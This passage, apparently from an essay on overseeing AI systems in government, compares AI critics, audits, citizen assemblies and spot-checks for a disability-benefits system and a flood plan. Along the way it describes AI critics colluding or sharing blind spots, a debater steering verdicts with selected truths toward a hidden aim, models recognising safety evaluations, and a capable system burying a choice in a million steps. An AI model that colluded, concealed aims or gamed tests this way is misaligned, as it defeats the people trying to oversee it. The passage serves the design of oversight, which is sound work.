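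The last remedies concern governance. The people who build a system should not control the tests for collusion, and outsiders should review the arrangement periodically. Agencies can rotate both the systems and the staff who oversee them, try new systems on low-stakes work first, and give a named person the power to suspend them. The main obstacle is that people can't supervise millions of exchanges a day, and if they delegate the supervision to another AI system, they need a reason to trust that one too.

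None of these measures deals with mistakes that several systems share without colluding. To detect these, officials can plant known errors, as they would to test human reviewers, and compare which ones each critic misses. Suppose they put 200 errors into draft refusal letters, and one critic finds 160 while another finds 150. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about ten and together find 190. If they instead both miss 30, together they find 170, only ten more than the first critic finds alone. The correlation of their misses is then about 0.58. Officials who looked only at each critic's score would miss this overlap and greatly overestimate how many errors the pair catches.

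Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find where judges fail, because an average correlation can be misleading. If only a few critics misjudge claims involving mental illness, the average correlation may be low even as majority verdicts on those claims become unreliable. The planted errors should therefore cover many kinds of claim, and officials should replace them often so that the critics can't learn to recognise them.

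When nobody knows the right answer, officials can still look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models both accept both statements, they share at least one error. In the worst case, 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false, and this test could establish that at least 11 percent were. The test can't detect an error when both models consistently accept the same false statement and reject its opposite, and a well-trained disability system may rarely contradict itself.

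### How exposed each design is

Of the four designs, the one that uses AI critics is the most vulnerable to collusion and shared errors. One critic that reviews the same planning system every month meets most of Drexler's conditions for collusion. A government could use several critics and let any one of them send the plan back with a valid objection, so that all of them would have to collude to protect it. This rule doesn't help when every critic misses the fault, as all nine of Kohli's judges did on about 5 percent of questions. The human judge won't catch it either, because she rules only on objections that a critic raises.

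Audit bodies are less exposed to shared errors if they take their own measurements. An auditor who sends a surveyor to the embankment can discover that the planning system and its critic both used the wrong height. The risk grows as auditors rely more on AI tools to read files and assess arguments. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model above a more accurate Llama model. Auditors should test their tools for errors shared with the system they are auditing, because coming from a different supplier doesn't prove that a tool is independent.

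Auditors also need to be careful when they count AI verdicts. Ten models that each review the same 100 files produce 1,000 verdicts, but not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. In up to 28 percent of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, treating every verdict as independent produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each case once. An audit office that made this mistake could easily announce an improvement in the disability system that was due only to chance.

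Citizen assemblies are well protected from shared AI errors on questions of value, because members decide for themselves whether property prices should determine who gets an embankment. They are much more vulnerable on questions of fact. If the planning system, the critic and the AI adviser that writes the briefing all rely on the same faulty soil survey, 25 people who form their opinions independently will still start from the same mistake, and any bias they share will add to it. Members may also never consider an option that all three systems leave out, such as moving the lowest district to higher ground. Engineers who took their own soil samples and residents who remember earlier floods could correct some of these errors and omissions if the assembly is free to call them.

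Spot-checks are the least exposed to collusion and shared errors, provided that a public draw picks the cases and doctors decide them from fresh evidence. Collusion between AI systems cannot change the result of a new walking test. A ministry could lose this protection by giving the reviews to an AI model to save money. If 5 percent of decisions were wrong and errors were correlated at 0.5, an AI reviewer as accurate as the disability system would approve about 26 of the 50 wrong decisions in a sample of 1,000. The more alike the two systems were, the fewer errors the published results would show. A benefits law should therefore reserve the reviews for people, or at least have doctors re-examine a few hundred of the cases that the AI reviewer approved.

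## Combining the four designs

The four designs catch different failures. An auditor with a surveyor can show that an embankment is lower than the flood plan assumes, which a citizen assembly would probably never notice. But the auditor has no special authority to say whether the plan may rank districts by property value, a question the assembly can address.

| Failure | Expert audit bodies | AI critics | Citizen assemblies | Spot-checks |
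|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | Good, where auditors measure for themselves | Fair, with access to outside evidence | Poor, apart from local knowledge | Good for claims and single measurements |
| Invalid inference | Fair, where software or outcomes can expose it | Good, if the critic can find the step | Poor, though members can notice an unanswered objection | Good for claims, poor for a long argument |
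| Unacceptable values | Can reveal the choice but not judge it | Can reveal the choice but not judge it | Good | Can show who gains and who loses |
| Pretext | Fair for claims, poor for the flood plan | Poor | Poor without auditors' evidence | Fair for claims, if the sample includes awards |

Critics are poor at detecting pretext even when a debate reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often win with many truthful arguments, so it can choose the ones that also serve a hidden aim. In their mathematical model of cross-examination, small biases in a debater's estimates don't change the verdict, but the information they convey can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A planning system that favoured one district could mention every cost overrun in the others without saying anything false. Holland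 and colleagues suggest that the critic look for biases that persist over several rounds, which makes the tactic harder but gives the judge more to check.

### One arrangement for both tasks

For the disability claims, the ministry seals every decision at the end of the month, and an AI critic from another supplier reads all the letters. Officials rule on its objections. A public draw picks about 80 claims a month, including some the critic passed, and doctors decide them without seeing the original decision. Auditors alter files and run them again to test whether the stated reasons are pretexts, and they check facts such as walking-test results against clinics' records. Every few years, an assembly recommends how many wrongful refusals the public should tolerate to prevent wrongful payments, and parliament sets the limit.

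The sample also provides an estimate of what share of errors the critic catches, which the critic's objections alone can't provide. Suppose the doctors find that 50 of the year's 1,000 sampled decisions were wrong, and that the critic had objected to 35 of those 50. The critic then catches about 70 percent of the errors and misses roughly 15,000 wrong decisions a year (the true figure is probably between 8,000 and 25,000).

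The flood plan needs a different order of work. The assembly should meet first to discuss what the plan ought to protect, because if it rejects the ranking of districts after a year of engineering, the engineers have to start again. Auditors then check the soil survey and the embankment heights, because everyone else relies on both. Next, the ministry publishes the full rationale, several critics attack it, and an engineer rules on each disputed step. Finally, the assembly meets again to check whether the plan follows its advice and whether the ministry has answered the surviving objections.

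*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes a similar sequence for automated systems that run buildings, power and transport. Before such a system starts work, it runs in "shadow mode", making decisions that have no effect. Community groups and operators then test its assumptions in a joint exercise, and the city must publicly approve it. The disability system could also decide six months of claims in shadow mode while officials' decisions took effect. A flood plan can't be tested this way, but engineers could run its rainfall model alongside the existing forecasts for a few winters.

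### Pointing to a step and picking one at random

If one of the flood plan's million steps is fatally wrong, an auditor who picks steps at random must read 950,000 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. At a step a minute, that would take her more than eight years. Her chance of success grows only in proportion to her reading, because she learns almost nothing about the rest from each sound step. If an AI critic searches the plan and points to the faulty step, she has to check only that one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models need as few checks as their theorem implies.

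Some financial software already uses pointing. An "optimistic rollup" processes transactions outside Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, then publishes the transaction data and claimed results on it so that anyone can repeat the calculation. *Specular* (2022) describes how anyone can contest a result during a fixed period before it becomes final. If someone does, the two sides repeatedly narrow their dispute to a smaller part of the calculation until they disagree about a single step, which the ledger's software checks. One honest participant who is paying attention can stop a false result. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) explains that these systems fine people who post false results and people who challenge correct ones, because either group could otherwise overwhelm the process.

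This method works well for the flood plan's calculations, because a step in a computer program has a definite right answer, but poorly for its forecasts, which don't. *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that the method depends on at least one diligent watcher, a weakness that a government would inherit, and proposes random tests of whether the watchers are paying attention. If official plans are nearly always sound, a critic's operator who is paid only for valid objections will earn almost nothing, and may cut the computing power used to search for faults. Officials should therefore plant faults in some of the plans they send to critics, at random and without warning.

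Sampling is still necessary when a government needs to know how common errors are. A critic can find a thousand bad refusal letters without revealing whether another thousand or fifty thousand remain. Random soil samples along the river could also expose mistakes in the survey that a critic relying on the same survey would miss.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the disability system makes 50,000 wrong decisions a year, and three checks each miss 20 percent of them. If the checks miss errors independently, 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) of the wrong decisions get past all three, or 400 a year.

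Now suppose that 10 percent of all the errors lie in a blind spot common to all three checks, perhaps because all of them misread evidence about mental illness. Each check still misses 20 percent overall, so it must miss about 11 percent of the errors outside the blind spot. Very few of those get past all three, but everything in the blind spot does:

0.1 + 0.9 × (0.111)³ ≈ 0.101

About 10.1 percent of the errors, or 5,060 decisions, now get through. A fourth check of the same kind would lower the number only to about 5,010, and a hundred more could not bring it below 5,000. A much worse check that missed 40 percent of all errors, but missed them independently of the other checks, would cut it to about 2,000. Doctors from outside the ministry might be such a check, but they would have to review every claim, since a spot-check corrects only the claims in the sample.

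Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses among seven methods for keeping AI systems safe by asking which of seven conditions might defeat each method. They thought five of the conditions could defeat debate, two could defeat a method that reads and adjusts a model's internal activity, and only one could defeat both. These are exploratory judgments rather than measurements, but they support pairing AI critics with auditors who can inspect the model itself.

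Teams that work separately can still make the same mistakes. In a classic experiment, Knight and Leveson had programmers independently write versions of the same software, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the 48 new programs, written with 23 different models, also shared many failures. Combining several versions still made the software more reliable on average, so extra layers of checking are worth keeping, although shared errors are a reason to expect less from them.

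The arithmetic above also depends on numbers that nobody has for a real arrangement. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) says a key unanswered question is whether the protective layers around AI systems fail independently enough to give real assurance. An AI administration could begin to answer this question by putting the same planted errors through every layer and counting how many get past all of them.

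### When every check needs the same ability

Rost thinks that checks which are independent today would start to fail together under a much more capable government. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, for example, but its governor still has to answer questions from legislators, whose own economists can tell whether inflation is on target. Politicians can also eventually replace the governor. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. But Rost argues that they all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the bank's performance for themselves. If an AI system became so capable that its overseers lost that ability, its explanations would mean little to them, they couldn't judge its answers, and they wouldn't know when to replace it.

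Rost looked for early signs of this in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which rates six existing arrangements on six qualities, including legitimacy, accountability and corrigibility (whether anyone can correct or stop the system). Rost rated the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies as strained or failing on all six, and the UK's AI Security Institute on four. European AI law and American sentencing tools were strained or failing on three each, nuclear inspection on two, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices that use AI, on one.

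Rost argues that only some qualities require overseers to understand the system. A regulator can order a shutdown without knowing how a system works, as the FDA can when it recalls a device. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without being as clever as the people who built them. But people can't properly contest a decision unless they understand what the system is doing to them. Rost therefore expects legitimacy and people's power to contest decisions to weaken first.

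The ratings only slightly support that order. Legitimacy was strained or failing in four of the six cases, and corrigibility in three. The ratings are also one person's judgments, and Rost acknowledges that the arrangements governing the most capable systems are among the newest and weakest, so the low ratings may reflect poor design rather than a gap in ability.

Several checks in the combined arrangement don't require people to evaluate the AI system's reasoning. Anyone can repeat the public draw, and a surveyor can measure an embankment no matter how capable the system that designed it is. Testing for pretext with altered files requires only counting, although a system that recognises the test can defeat it. Rost cites evidence that some leading models detect safety evaluations with close to 80 percent accuracy.

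Other checks depend heavily on human understanding. Doctors who decide claims again can't recognise an error that is beyond medical knowledge, and an auditor's opinion of the flood plan's overall reasoning is worth little if she can't follow it. These two checks would probably weaken together, as Rost predicts. The assembly is better placed because its members can reject a ranking by property value without understanding hydraulics. But somebody has to tell them that the plan contains such a ranking, and a very capable system could bury it in a million steps.

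Cross-examination reduces the judge's task to a single step, and developers can improve the critic as they improve the planning system. Rost considers only a single AI authority, but says parts of the analysis would change if several systems with different goals checked one another. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) develops that idea. Human organisations use auditors, anonymous peer review and restricted access to information so that they don't have to rely on everyone being honest. Designers can enforce such rules more strictly on AI systems, for example by never giving a critic the name of a plan's author.

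A group of AI systems could therefore compensate for people's limited ability to judge inferences, but only if the systems don't collude or share the same errors. If people can no longer judge an inference without AI help, they will depend on the systems being free of collusion and shared errors whenever they can't test an inference against outcomes. People would still have their own measurements and the power to stop the system.

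### What should follow a failed check

The UK's AI Security Institute could not compel a company to provide a model or block its release when Rost rated it, however alarming its findings. A government's checks need consequences set by law in advance, and the body that orders them should not be the ministry that runs the system. The law could provide for the following:

| Finding | Immediate effect | Who orders it | What ends it |
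|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong refusal | The claimant gets paid while an official decides the claim again | The reviewer | The new decision |
| Too many errors in one type of claim | Officials take over that type | The audit office for 60 days, then a court | A fresh sample with an error rate below the limit |
| Strong evidence of pretext | The system stops deciding claims, and officials reopen the affected refusals | A court, at the auditors' request | A replacement system passes the same tests |
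| An objection that changes the flood plan's recommendation | Work stops on the affected embankments | An independent planning tribunal | The revised plan survives another round of criticism |
| The assembly rejects the ranking of districts | The ministry must revise the ranking or defend it | Parliament | A vote in parliament |

The burden of proof should shift from the critic to the ministry when a check fails. Until then, the critic has to name a faulty step. Once the sample shows too many errors, the ministry should have to prove that its system is fit to resume, because it holds the records and can run the tests.

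Courts often respond to bad reasons by sending the decision back for better ones, as the U.S. Supreme Court did with the census question. For a human agency, this takes time and is somewhat embarrassing. An AI system can write a new rationale for the same decision in seconds, so a different decision-maker should look at the case after a finding of pretext.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) suggests how judges could supervise agencies' AI systems without becoming AI experts. Agencies would keep a file on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Courts would defer to an agency because it had audited its system against set standards, rather than because of its general expertise. A large enough change to the model would count as a change to the rule it applies and would require a new public procedure. This would stop an agency from passing an audit with one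 model and then using another. But a court that checks only whether an audit took place will miss a lenient one, so it should also ask how many planted errors the auditors found.

The power to suspend a system is useless if nobody else can do its work. Suppose officials had to decide 100,000 claims a year themselves, at two hours each. That would require about 100 trained people, and a ministry that has automated everything may no longer employ them. The ministry should keep such a group and give them real claims to decide so that they stay in practice.

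Delay also does harm. Caputo describes how the US government spent three years changing one number in its standard for fine-particle air pollution, which involved processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page preamble. Adding four kinds of check to every decision could easily make such delays longer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends stronger authorisation, with fewer shared weaknesses, for decisions that could have more serious consequences, but says officials must also weigh urgency and the harm delay could cause.

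For the flood plan, they can estimate that harm. Suppose the basin has a 2 percent chance each year of a flood that would cost $4 billion, and the embankments would cut this to 0.5 percent. Each year of delay then adds $60 million in expected damage and probably some deaths. A six-month period for criticism costs $30 million. If it has a 5 percent chance of exposing a flaw that would otherwise cost $1 billion, it saves $50 million on average and is worth the wait. A further six months with only a 1 percent chance of finding such a flaw would save $10 million on average and cost another $30 million. The ministry could reduce the harm from waiting by starting on embankments that appear in every version of the plan.

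Rollups face the same choice. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) notes that the challenge period must be long enough for an honest challenger to get a message through even if someone tries to block it, but that every result must wait at least that long. A ministry could block critics more simply by releasing its data late, so the period should begin only once critics have all the data they need.

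### Why the public must be able to object

A purely technical arrangement covers only the questions its designers thought of. The sealed records, for example, can't include people who never applied. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) argues that people outside an institution need to be able to challenge its decisions collectively, in addition to any consultation it offers. The paper is mainly about AI companies, but its three conditions apply at least as well to a government: people must be able to organise, power must be divided, and there must be sources of information the institution doesn't control.

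One example of public pressure is the response to Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that unlawfully demanded repayments from people on welfare. Several channels helped expose it. People complained to the department and campaigned on social media, a whistleblower prompted press coverage, and lawyers brought class actions. An ombudsman, several Senate committees and finally a Royal Commission investigated. These checks worked slowly, and the scheme harmed many people before it ended. But a minister who controlled one channel would still have faced the others.

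Cohen and Suzor, quoting the criminologist John Braithwaite, favour "many semi-autonomous powers recursively checking one another". They warn against giving one body the simple power to remove another. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman without giving clear and persuasive reasons, and pressure from staff and investors soon brought him back. A court that suspends an AI administration should publish detailed reasons, partly because millions of people waiting for benefits will want to know why it was suspended. Auditors and judges also need protection from dismissal, since companies have dissolved or ignored several of their AI ethics boards.

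*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) observes that human checks and balances make it harder for one party to fail unnoticed and for several to fail together. The combined arrangement can't rule out failure, but it can have the same effects if different people appoint the auditors, run the assembly and choose the critics' suppliers. If one ministry controls all three, the arrangement has in effect only one check.

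Claimants also need a way to act together. An AI administration could answer each of a million complaints politely and at length without any claimant learning that thousands of others had received the same refusal. Parliament could let a disability organisation bring one case on behalf of them all, and give it access to the auditors' data and public money to hire its own doctors and AI critic.
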